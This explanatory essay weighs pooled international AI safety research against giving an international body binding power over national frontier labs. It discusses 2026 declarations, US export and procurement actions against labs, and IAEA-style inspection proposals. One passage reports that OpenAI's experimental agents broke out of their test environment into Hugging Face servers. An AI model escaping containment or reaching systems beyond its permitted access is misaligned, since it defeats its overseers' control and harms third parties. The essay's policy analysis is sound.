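# International pooling of AI safety research when states keep control of their own frontier labs

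## What a shared safety agency could and could not control

International pooling of AI safety research means that several states share money, staff, data, computing power or results to make advanced AI systems safer. Safety research means testing and understanding these systems, making them behave as intended and preventing their misuse. In the arrangement discussed here, one international body does or coordinates this research, and each state keeps control of the companies on its territory that build the most capable systems.

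Suppose a dozen governments fund an agency with its own charter, budget, scientists and computers. Two of the members are home to the companies whose models the agency most needs to study. The agency may ask those companies for access, publish what it finds and offer them better methods. It cannot order any of them to delay a model, open a data centre to visitors or stop training, because the governments have kept the legal authority to give such orders for themselves.

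Governments twice came close to addressing what a shared safety agency could control in the autumn of 2026. On 21 September, leaders and ministers from twenty countries and the President of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked members of the United Nations to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI models pass agreed levels of capability. The call is not binding, and *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times) pointed out that it creates no agency and names no thresholds. Seven weeks later, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). They promised a common framework for evaluating models and a public store of non-sensitive findings,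 but left oversight of the companies to "competent national authorities".

### Frontier labs and the states that host them

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains the most capable AI models of its time, usually a private company under one state's law. Few states have one. According to Chatham House, a British international affairs institute, most of the leading labs are in the United States and China, and this is still true at the end of 2026. The American labs include OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude), Google, Meta and xAI. Google DeepMind is based in London but American-owned. The best-known Chinese labs include DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. In June 2026 The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* described the Chinese models as slightly behind the American ones and much cheaper. Smaller developers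 include Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada.

The United States and China, the two main host states, have not joined the autumn's declarations. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, listed both as missing in September, along with the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India. The United Kingdom, France and Japan then signed in Paris. Three large American companies, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, also signed there, but the US government, which can restrict them, did not.

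A state's national programme consists of the frontier labs, computing and public research that it can direct, restrict or license. In the United States, the programme is mostly competing private firms, though the term may suggest a ministry with a plan. The government's power over these firms is easy to overlook when officials are not using it.

### How a state controls a private company

American officials used several levers in 2026, and the episodes show what a shared agency would be working around.

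Export rules proved the most forceful. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the country, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had turned up only minor flaws that other public models could also find, but it complied. It could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, for 18 days according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first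 known American use of export powers against a particular frontier model. The Commerce Department dropped the restriction on 30 June, after Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

An international agency employs foreign nationals almost by definition. The June order, as Anthropic described its wording, would have immediately cut off most of such an agency's staff from the two models, even if the company had promised them access. Only the US government could have exempted them.

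States can also use their purchasing power to put pressure on labs, though courts can limit this. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and in letters of 3 March the department declared the company a supply-chain risk. No American company had received that designation before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) quotes President Trump's order that every federal agency stop using Anthropic's technology. The company sued, and in August a federal judge, Rita Lin, found the designation unlawful (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Within days, on 3 September, a Pentagon official said it still stood, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms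 Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

Sometimes officials ask a lab to limit a release without ordering it to. In June two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. A source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said that the request was due to the model's capability and that the government did not intend to become more heavy-handed. OpenAI agreed, and said in a blog post quoted by Fortune (2026) that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, then examined the model, and OpenAI released it widely in July. A White House official denied in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had approved the release: "No such permission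 is required or granted." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, however, resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited by Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. It is hard to say how much the order imposed on Anthropic two weeks earlier influenced OpenAI's decision to agree, as OpenAI had already been talking to officials before that order.

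Licensing, which bars anyone from releasing a model without a permit, is the most formal control. The United States has renounced it, at least on paper. Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme and, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, expressly ruled out any reading that would allow compulsory licences or clearance. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* reports that developers may offer the government early access for up to 30 days, cut from 90 in earlier drafts. But ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration used export law to take Fable 5 offline, which affected the company much as losing a licence would have. The European Union and California, by contrast, impose binding duties on developers by statute.

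A classified benchmark determines which models fall under the voluntary scheme. The White House finished the framework in August but had still not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. A shared agency could run its own tests on an American model and have no way to compare them with the ones the American government relies on.

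Older American controls would still affect a shared agency that moved software, chips or money across borders. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) mentions the list of export-controlled goods, which researchers may have to consult before they work with foreign partners, and the committee that screens foreign investment.

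### The kinds of safety research

How far an agency depends on the goodwill of labs and their governments varies with the research it wants to do.

Testing means giving a model tasks to find out what it can do and where it fails. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic had its own teams, private testers, the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) attack the model for thousands of hours. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model. A researcher might look for a pattern of internal activity that appears whenever the model handles a false statement, then suppress the pattern and see whether the model's answers change.

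Training for intended behaviour changes the model itself. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and further training makes answers like the ones they prefer more likely. Bucknall and colleagues use this method as their example of a capability externality, a gain in a model's abilities that is a side effect of safety research. Users wanted the better-behaved model because it was also more useful.

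Safeguards against misuse, such as a filter that blocks requests for help breaking into a computer network, are added around a finished model. Verification covers technical means of checking claims about a model, a data centre or a training run. Unlike the other areas, it often examines a building or a company's statements rather than a model. For example, a tamper-proof log could let an outsider confirm that a data centre's chips had not run a larger training job than the owner declared.

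An agency with its own computers could do much of this on models that anyone can download. Chatham House suggests that some interpretability work may not need the latest models, and much of the work on verification needs chips and engineers more than any company's secrets. But testing a new model before release, including whether its safeguards hold, requires access to that model. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) examined a joint research body, which it called an AI Safety Project, and named access to models as one of its main difficulties, along with the risk of drawing safety researchers away from the labs. Chatham House similarly concludes that a body devoted to safety would probably not own the most capable systems and would depend on what the companies chose to tell it.

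### A ladder of powers

Ho and colleagues also listed the functions an international body might perform, from supporting research to controlling the chips and data that go into a model. The ladder below adapts their list, starting with the powers that require a state to give up the least and ending with the one that would take its programme away.

| Power | What the body may do | A known example | Authority it needs |
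|---|---|---|---|
| Convene | Bring governments and companies together | The UN General Assembly, with an informal meeting on AI due on 15 December 2026 | None |
| Publish assessments | Weigh the evidence and report on it | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | None |
| Fund or do research | Pay scientists, run laboratories and computers | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | None |
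| Test with consent | Examine a model that its developer hands over | AISI, a national institute that also tests foreign companies' models | None |
| Set binding standards | Write rules that member states must apply | The International Civil Aviation Organization | Over states |
| Inspect | Send people or instruments to check compliance | The International Atomic Energy Agency | Over states, with entry to sites |
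| Own the programme | Hold the dangerous technology itself | The Atomic Development Authority, a plan from after the Second World War that states never carried out | Over the technology |

The agency described at the start could hold the first four powers. Two of these, research and testing with consent, would set it apart from a conference or a panel of experts. No international body in the table tests AI models. National institutes do that, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links them, works on making their methods comparable.

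The important difference is between voluntary testing and binding standards. A lab that declines a voluntary test breaks no rule, and neither does a government that forbids the lab to take part. Once a standard is binding, refusal is a breach. Even then, the state keeps a role. The International Civil Aviation Organization, for example, adopts standards but does not give orders to airlines. Governments put the standards into national law or give notice that they differ, and national regulators deal with the companies. A state loses control gradually as a shared agency's powers increase, and loses it completely only when those powers are at their greatest.

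A shared agency also need not take on its functions in a fixed order. The September signatories have in mind an institution that would convene meetings, set standards and help with verification, but they did not ask for it to run a laboratory.

### Coordination and collaboration

Much of the argument depends on what a shared agency would be coordinating, and "coordination" can mean different things. Bucknall and colleagues use it for parties that acknowledge common views or agree on common goals and then pursue them independently, in parallel. They use "collaboration" for parties that pursue a goal jointly, and "cooperation" for both. They concede that scholars do not agree on these terms.

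Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union reaffirmed a shared intent to guide AI towards good uses. The text itself led to no joint work. Their example of collaboration is a safety testing exercise that the American and British AI safety institutes carried out together.

The Paris signatories promised both coordination and pooling. A common evaluation framework that every country applies through its own authorities is coordination. The public store of test results and tools would be a modest form of pooling, and also collaboration if several institutes built the tools together. None of this requires authority over a lab. A joint decision to hold back a dangerous model would also be coordination, as Bucknall and colleagues use the word. An agency could supply evidence and a place to meet for that decision,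 but the governments that host the labs would have to act.

Some researchers and officials think it sensible to pool safety research and leave control of the labs to the states. Others think that research without power over the labs will not prevent the worst outcomes, and want an international body that can set binding limits and check compliance. A third group would keep safety research under national control too, because sharing it could give rivals capabilities or secrets.

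## The case for pooling research and leaving the labs to the states

In 2023 Ho and colleagues proposed the AI Safety Project, one of the fuller plans for pooling safety research. Several of the eleven authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, was also an author, and he made a proposal of his own the same year.

### The AI Safety Project

The Project would be a research institution with large computers and its own engineers. It would negotiate with the companies for access to advanced models. Its researchers would measure how reliable models are and what dangerous things they can do, and look for training methods that curb risky behaviour and for safe ways to release and monitor a finished system. Ho and colleagues envisaged it on the scale of CERN or ITER, the international fusion experiment. But they saw no need for it to be intergovernmental,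 because so much of the expertise is in companies and civil society.

They expected the US and British governments to lead the work with frontier labs and civil society groups, because these were the parties most worried about the risks. More countries would join later, so that developers around the world would take the results seriously. The prediction now looks doubtful for the US, which signed neither of the autumn 2026 declarations.

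The main attraction of pooling research is size. A famous institution with exceptional computers might draw in researchers who would otherwise work on something else, and they would hear about each other's results sooner. Ho and colleagues add in a footnote that safety is a public good and so tends to be underfunded, and that the Project would let states fund it together.

They acknowledge that a researcher with access to a model might copy its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), imitate it by collecting its answers, or learn enough to rebuild it. Labs therefore have commercial reasons to refuse access, and a leak could spread dangerous technology. The Project could reduce the risk by limiting membership and by giving each team only the access its work requires. People who design tests can often do their work by sending a model questions and reading the replies, but interpretability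 researchers need the weights.

Staffing is another problem, because safety researchers who leave a lab lose touch with how its newest systems work, and the lab has fewer people who might spot a danger. Ho and colleagues suggest joint appointments to address this.

The Project would leave national labs untouched, and its designers doubt that this is enough. They also take no position on whether it would be the most effective way to do the research. Their table of what each function can achieve gives safety research a "maybe" for ensuring that companies develop AI safely. Setting standards gets a "yes", but they assign that function to a separate organisation.

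### Who would run it and who would pay

Elliot Jones, writing for Chatham House, describes a body closer to the original CERN. Governments would pay for it directly, and a treaty would give it the immunities of an international organisation. Jones thinks these would leave it better protected from political pressure than any national laboratory. Each member state has one vote on CERN's council, and he suggests that a similar rule would make it harder for one government or company to take over. The institute would make things that companies have little reason to make for others, such as benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), auditing tools and datasets for finding harmful bias. It could grow faster than a physics laboratory, because its operators could keep adding chips and servers.

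Jones presents the institute as a complement to national regulation and would leave the labs where they are. He is not sure it is worth building and warns that it could prove "too expensive, too cumbersome, or simply unnecessary". Some risks appear only when people use a system, so they may not show up in a laboratory. He also doubts that the labs' voluntary promises of access will mean much without hard legal requirements. This is a large concession because only states can impose such requirements, so the institute would depend on host governments using the powers that the plan leaves to them.

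Kevin Frazier, an American law professor, goes furthest in putting research ahead of regulation. In *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* (2024), he argues that good research on risks needs money, expertise and independence, and that national bodies fall short on all three. One of his examples is the National AI Research Resource, a proposed public computing service in the United States. Its planners wanted $2.6 billion at the start and a little under $1 billion a year to serve about 19,000 users, all in the United States or affiliated with American organisations. Frazier expects Congress would want innovation in return for its money, leaving less room to study risks.

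Yet Frazier thinks a copy of CERN is unlikely to work. Twelve European states with much in common founded CERN for pure science, and several later closed national laboratories in its favour. Governments that see AI as a source of military and economic power will hold more back. He therefore prefers something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose experts review existing research and agree the results with governments. The AI version would have to report much more often than the IPCC, which takes six or seven years over each assessment.

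A panel of this kind would leave the labs alone, but Frazier gives up much of his argument by settling for it. He wants an international body because only pooled money can buy enough data and chips, and a panel that reviews other people's papers needs far less of both. It also cannot run new experiments. He replies, in part, that checking AI research may cost more than checking climate research.

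Another option is to pool only the money. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists from China and the West. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of computing's Turing Award, attended the September 2024 meeting in Venice, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the participants proposed Global AI Safety and Verification Funds. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay into the funds, and independent researchers around the world would do the research.

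The scientists wanted the funds to reach "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development. At the time, Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reported a bolder target of a third. The UK government's Alignment Project, a working fund of this type, is much smaller. The government has put together a little over £15 million for it, with foreign partners, companies and civil society taking part.

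The Venice statement's proposed funds would not by themselves constrain national labs, but its other proposals would. Developers would have to give their national authorities a safety case, a reasoned demonstration that a system is safe, before releasing a model above certain levels of capability. An international body would ensure that states adopted minimum measures such as a register of models. Eventually, states could deny market access to those that broke the common standards.

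Bengio (2023) told a US Senate committee in July that governments should fund much more open research on safety. He also asked for secure laboratories in different places, under multilateral oversight, to develop defences against rogue AI systems and people who misuse AI. Some of these defences would be shared and others classified. He developed the idea in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), an essay for the *Journal of Democracy* that September.

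Bengio's summary, *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, describes non-profit laboratories that would be separate from governments but work under rules with an international and democratic mandate. Spreading them out would keep one failure from ending the whole effort and prevent any single laboratory from becoming too powerful. The network would not take over any country's companies, but in comments to a US advisory committee, Bengio proposed it alongside a treaty and international monitoring, which would constrain those companies.

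Only some of these people would pool research and leave the labs to the states. The Venice scientists and Bengio also want limits on the labs, and they support pooling partly because governments could start on it sooner.

### The argument for starting with research

If one team works out how to tell when a model is hiding a dangerous ability during a test, other labs can use the method at little extra cost, and the team can keep using it too. Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else and nobody can be shut out. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at institutions in China, the West and the Gulf, argues that safety knowledge often comes close to this. Patents can slow its spread for a while, but AI researchers have traditionally published openly. Computers, money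 and skilled staff can't be shared in the same way, because a chip that is running one experiment can't run another. Members of a shared agency could therefore all use its results but still disagree about who gets to use its computers.

Because everyone benefits from the results, each state has a reason to let others pay. A new testing method might cost $100 million to develop and be worth $30 million to each of ten states, a total of $300 million. Any state that paid alone would lose $70 million, so none would do it. If they split the cost, each would pay $10 million and gain $20 million after costs. Blomquist and colleagues explain that companies face the same problem, because a lab bears the whole cost of its safety work while much of the benefit goes to others.

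Labs already have good reason to pay for training that makes a model more useful as well as better behaved. They have less reason to develop tests for other companies' models, or ways for a foreign government to check their claims, so common funding for safety research would add most there.

Pooling is harder to justify when some states are very large. If one of the ten states stood to gain $150 million from the method, it would pay the full $100 million and the other nine would benefit for free. Blomquist and colleagues accept that great powers may provide some AI safety in this way while pursuing their own interests. The United States and China are the obvious candidates, and the more they do alone, the less a shared agency adds. But Blomquist and colleagues warn that great powers acting separately may push each other into a race, which would undo some of the benefit.

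The case for leaving the labs to the states is mostly political. Frazier lists signs that governments will not hand over their AI industries: South Korea's aim of becoming one of the top three AI powers, French subsidies for national "champions", and American restrictions on chip sales to China. Nothing in 2026 suggests they have changed their minds. Even the governments that signed the Paris declaration kept oversight of the companies for themselves.

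Supporters conclude that states should soon pool whatever research they are willing to share. The Venice scientists argued that the basic research has to be finished and tested before the most advanced systems arrive. If governments first spend ten years negotiating over who controls the labs, the methods may not be ready in time. The scientists also asked states to keep cooperation on safety separate from competition over capabilities. IDAIS met again in Shanghai in July 2025 and repeated the call for international cooperation.

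Supporters also hope that joint work will make stronger agreements possible later. An arms-control treaty does little if the parties cannot check on each other, and neither side will trust a monitoring device that the other has built in secret. The Venice scientists therefore wanted researchers from different countries to develop verification methods together and try to break them. Even a state that refuses inspections today could take part, and if it later changed its mind, the tools and the people who understood them would already exist.

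The historical evidence for this is mixed. Gardels compares the Dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from East and West met from 1957 onwards, and credits Pugwash with influencing several arms-control treaties. But those conferences were conversations, not joint research. Gardels also co-founded the institute that hosted the Venice meeting. Frazier's example, the IPCC, is better because governments agreed on the science and then made a treaty. The panel's first report, in 1990, helped bring about the UN climate convention. But fossil fuels still dominate, as Blomquist and colleagues point out, so good research followed by a treaty did not solve the problem.

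### What supporters still have to show

Pooling is worthwhile only if states can share research on the topics that matter. Blomquist and colleagues think the main difficulty is that some safety work improves a model's capabilities and some requires highly capable models. Governments may therefore keep the results secret even though sharing them would make everyone safer.

Many supporters would start with evaluation. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026*, published by NYU's Center on International Cooperation in January 2026, lists six results that the new UN talks on AI should aim for, and the first is a common framework for evaluating frontier models. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff, 2026), people discussing the summer's AI summits generally agreed by August that the world needs independent evaluators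 besides the national safety institutes, but China also hopes to build an alternative set of institutions for governing AI. If two rival groups form, each could pool research among its members without sharing it with the other.

Evaluators need access to models, and none of these plans gives the shared body a right to it. The labs would have to agree to provide access, or their governments would have to make them. Intergovernmental status would protect the body's staff and papers, but it would not help the body get access to models, or exempt foreign researchers from an export order like the American one of June 2026.

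Members would also have to keep paying. About 25 countries voluntarily fund the IPCC, and in 2017 the Trump administration withdrew $2 million, nearly half of the annual operating budget. The panel survived on its reserves and extra money from other governments. An institute with thousands of chips to run could not make up a shortfall so easily, and Frazier wants its supporters to make long-term commitments. So far the sums are small. The national AI safety institutes announced a little over $11 million for research on synthetic content when their network first met, according to the American standards agency NIST.

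If the results are free to all, a state can stop paying and still use them. Ho and colleagues propose a partial remedy, in which the Project would publish whatever matters for safety, but members would jointly own its commercially valuable inventions or get cheap licences to them. This would give governments a reason to stay, but also a reason to steer the Project towards profitable inventions, which are likely to be the ones that make models more capable.

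Finally, the labs have to use what the researchers find. Bengio said in a statement to the US Senate in December 2023 that even if someone learns how to make AI systems behave as intended, all developers still have to adopt the precautions. Many will do so if a method is cheap or improves the product, but they may be less willing if it delays a release by three months or makes a model less useful.

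Frazier argues that national regulators will act on good research, especially if their governments helped to approve it. He gives the example of American car safety. Engineers at an institute funded by insurers crash cars and publish the results, and the government uses such findings to update the safety standards that carmakers must follow. A shared AI agency could do the research, but each host state would still have to write the rules. In the United States, which has renounced compulsory federal licences, a lab could turn down an expensive precaution and still release its model without federal permission.

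## The case for giving an international body power over the labs

Some campaigners consider a "CERN for AI" a distraction because they think safety suffers more from a lack of enforcement than a lack of shared research. They argue that labs and officials already know of precautions that nobody makes the labs take, and that another institute without powers would only identify more of them. They also complain that supporters of a "CERN for AI" mean very different things by it, from an institute that tests models to a merger of all the frontier labs. The version with the best chance of funding is a new European lab, which would start two or three generations of models behind the Americans and do little for safety.

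Supporters of an international body with power over the labs can point to an incident in July 2026, when experimental agents from OpenAI (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke out of their test environment and into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In October several hundred scientists described some incidents of this kind as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to Lowyat.NET's *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. If they are right, people already knew how to build a stronger test environment, and nobody with power over the company had insisted on one. But the scientists also wanted more research on containing AI systems and making them behave as intended, so the incidents do not show that only enforcement is missing.

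Campaigners who want an international body with real power disagree about what it should do. Some want it to inspect labs that stay under national control, while others want it to be a joint project that builds the most advanced systems.

### How nuclear inspectors check on states

The usual model for an inspectorate is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons must accept the agency's safeguards, a system for detecting whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to make a bomb. Each state declares what nuclear material it has and where, and its plant operators keep accounts of the material.

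The accounts work like a warehouse's. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships out 35 kg. It should have 105 kg left. If a stocktake finds 104 kg, the inspectors have to work out whether measurement error explains the missing kilogram or someone has taken it. The agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Inspectors take their own measurements and leave seals and cameras so that nobody can move material unnoticed between visits.

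This kind of accounting covers only what a state declares. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991. In response, the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997. It lets inspectors look more widely for undeclared activity, but only in states that agree to it.

The agency's safeguards can give other states warning, but they cannot force a determined government to stop, and the agency has little power to punish anyone. Its board of 35 states can refer a breach to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless a permanent member vetoes them. The board reported Iran in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. It had reported North Korea in 1993, but North Korea later announced that it was leaving the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006.

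The NPT also allows the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom and France to keep their nuclear weapons, and inspectors visit only the sites that these governments offer. This suits a treaty meant to stop more states from getting the bomb. But the most dangerous AI models will probably come from the states that are already ahead, so an AI inspectorate would need to inspect the United States and China, which have never had to accept the IAEA's full safeguards.

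### Inspecting chips and training runs

Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes tracking computing power the way the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tracks uranium. Frontier labs train their models on huge numbers of chips in large, visible buildings. Belfield puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, which is 10,000 times as many as for GPT-2. He also thinks chips would be easier to control than nuclear equipment, because only one to three companies can carry out many of the steps in making AI chips, while between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list.

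His scheme starts with national law. A company would have to notify its government before a very large training run (the usual threshold when he wrote was 10²⁶ FLOP). Later it might have to submit a safety case and wait for approval. The owners of large data centres would report how they use their chips, and auditors could check these reports by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with a secret training run might not answer in time. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was computing.

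An International AI Agency would then check that each state's rules met a common standard and that the government was applying them. Belfield would back this up with a Secure Chips Agreement, which would bar states without a certified system of regulation from importing the most advanced chips. Each chip would have an identity number and a register entry, and auditors would trace it from owner to owner.

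Belfield's agency would mostly supervise governments. A company would still answer to its national regulator, but a government that let its labs break the rules could lose its supply of chips. He would build the agency in stages, starting with joint evaluations and the existing network of safety institutes and ending with trial inspections of data centres. He accepts that this could take years or decades.

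The comparison with uranium works less well once training is over, because a thief can copy a model without removing the original, whereas stolen plutonium leaves a gap in the accounts. Inspectors could account for every chip in a country and still miss the copy. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing, so increasingly capable models fall below any fixed computing threshold. Belfield concedes that his proposals would be much less attractive if developers learned to spread training over many sites, or if extra computing stopped producing better models.

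*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes giving inspectors more direct power. Once a model passed a computing threshold, auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Under this "conditional treaty", governments would agree to the pause in advance, but labs could keep working until the audits gave a reason to stop them. Governments would have to pass new laws to give institutes such as AISI this power.

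There is little agreement on where to set the threshold. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4 was above all of these in 2023, and GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggled to stay on topic for a page, was above the lowest. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who proposed the lowest threshold, want governments to meet at least once a year to revise it. Other researchers think the figure may need changing every couple of months, which is very fast for a treaty.

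A pause also depends on what counts as proof and who must supply it. Scholefield and colleagues call the testing of AI models an immature science, and AISI has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Righetti, a researcher whom Scholefield and colleagues discuss, wants tests that would persuade politicians that a model is dangerous. His hypothetical example is a controlled trial of whether untrained people could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to show that their systems are safe. With tests this weak, officials will seldom order a pause if they must prove danger, and developers may never get permission to continue if they must prove safety.

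### What the calls of 2025 and 2026 asked for

Public appeals for international control have become common, but most of them ask for much less than an inspectorate.

In September 2025, more than 200 public figures launched a campaign for international "red lines", prohibitions on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to agree on such lines by the end of 2026, "with robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 people have now signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. The Chinese developer Z.ai has also signed.

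This is the clearest recent request for binding rules, although the signatories do not represent any government. The organisers leave the choice of red lines to later talks between scientists and diplomats, but their examples include a ban on letting AI systems decide to launch nuclear weapons. The organisers also leave open who would enforce the rules.

The leaders who signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026 do speak for governments, but they asked for less. They called on companies to accept "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks, and on governments to share reports of serious incidents, according to the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland. Each state would have to make the testing mandatory under its own law, and the signatories asked UN members only to "explore" an international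 institution. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared this institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison overstates their request, which did not include inspectors or anything like referral to the Security Council. Neither the United States nor China signed.

Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, agrees that the problem is enforcement but thinks the leaders are wrong to look to an international body to solve it. He argues that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on as before. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he says that the European Union and the United States could already act under European AI law and existing laws against hacking, and that prison sentences for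 executives or fines in the billions would soon end the reckless behaviour.

On 13 October, 463 AI experts from 34 countries published an open letter about models that can carry out cyberattacks. They wanted developers to cut these models off from outside networks by default, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*. Under their proposal, an international body would set standards for less strict forms of containment and keep a record of failures. Developers would have to report their security failures to it, and the reports would eventually become public. The reporting requirement would be binding if governments put it into law, but none of the three main recommendations would allow the body to enter a lab or halt a training run.

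Not everyone agreed that a new body was necessary. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter and has blamed the incidents mainly on poor engineering, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said a few days before the letter appeared that the EU's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue systems.

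In the Paris declaration of 9 November, also known as the Paris Call, developers promised to build in shutdown mechanisms for their models that work even during training and internal use. They also agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them a lot of discretion. Governments and companies promised to share warnings of serious incidents and to consider whether they need a new mechanism for doing so.

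The declaration has no penalties and creates no inspectors, and there are no shared limits on risk to enforce. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) complained about the declaration's lack of enforcement power. CeSIA's director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, was one of the two lead organisers of the red lines campaign. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris discussions, but his government did not sign.

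Accounts of who did sign differ. Government.nl lists nine governments and nine companies, but Stanciuc and BetaKit both counted six governments and ten companies. The three extra governments are Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Leaders from all three attended, and the declaration stayed open to new signatures, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), so they may have signed slightly later than the others. Later signing would not explain why Stanciuc lists the Japanese company Sakana AI and Government.nl does not.

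### Whether a leading state would let inspectors in

An inspectorate that could not enter American or Chinese data centres would miss most frontier AI development. Both governments have stayed out of declarations that would have required almost nothing of them, and American officials have openly opposed global rules for AI, so the two governments seem unlikely to accept foreign inspectors.

Belfield proposes making access to chips the reward for joining. This could work well on states that import their chips, but it would do little to persuade the United States, whose companies design the best ones and whose government already decides who may buy them. China has spent years under American chip controls and has responded by building up its own manufacturers. The threat of losing chips is therefore weakest against the two states the inspectorate most needs. The United States would have to join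 for some other reason, and could then help bring in the rest.

Supporters can point out that rivals have agreed to nuclear controls before. The United States and the Soviet Union both backed the NPT during the Cold War because neither wanted more states to have the bomb, but that treaty mostly restricted other countries. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a better precedent because both superpowers made similar concessions and let each other's inspectors visit their missile sites to check compliance. An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing might work the same way, with or without an international agency.

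Many campaigners would also start with a few prohibitions and add the inspectorate later. Governments dealt with the ozone layer in this order, signing a general convention in 1985, agreeing on limits in the Montreal Protocol two years later, and tightening the limits as the science improved. Amodei, of Anthropic, suggested something similar when he spoke to the UN Security Council on 23 September. According to ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026), he proposed beginning with narrow agreements that every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. He also wanted verification systems so states could check whether others were keeping their promises.

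Agreement on a ban on designing biological weapons may not lead to agreement on a limit on training, because the leading labs would give up little under the ban and a great deal under the limit. American and Chinese officials did at least meet on 20 September and pledge further discussions on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

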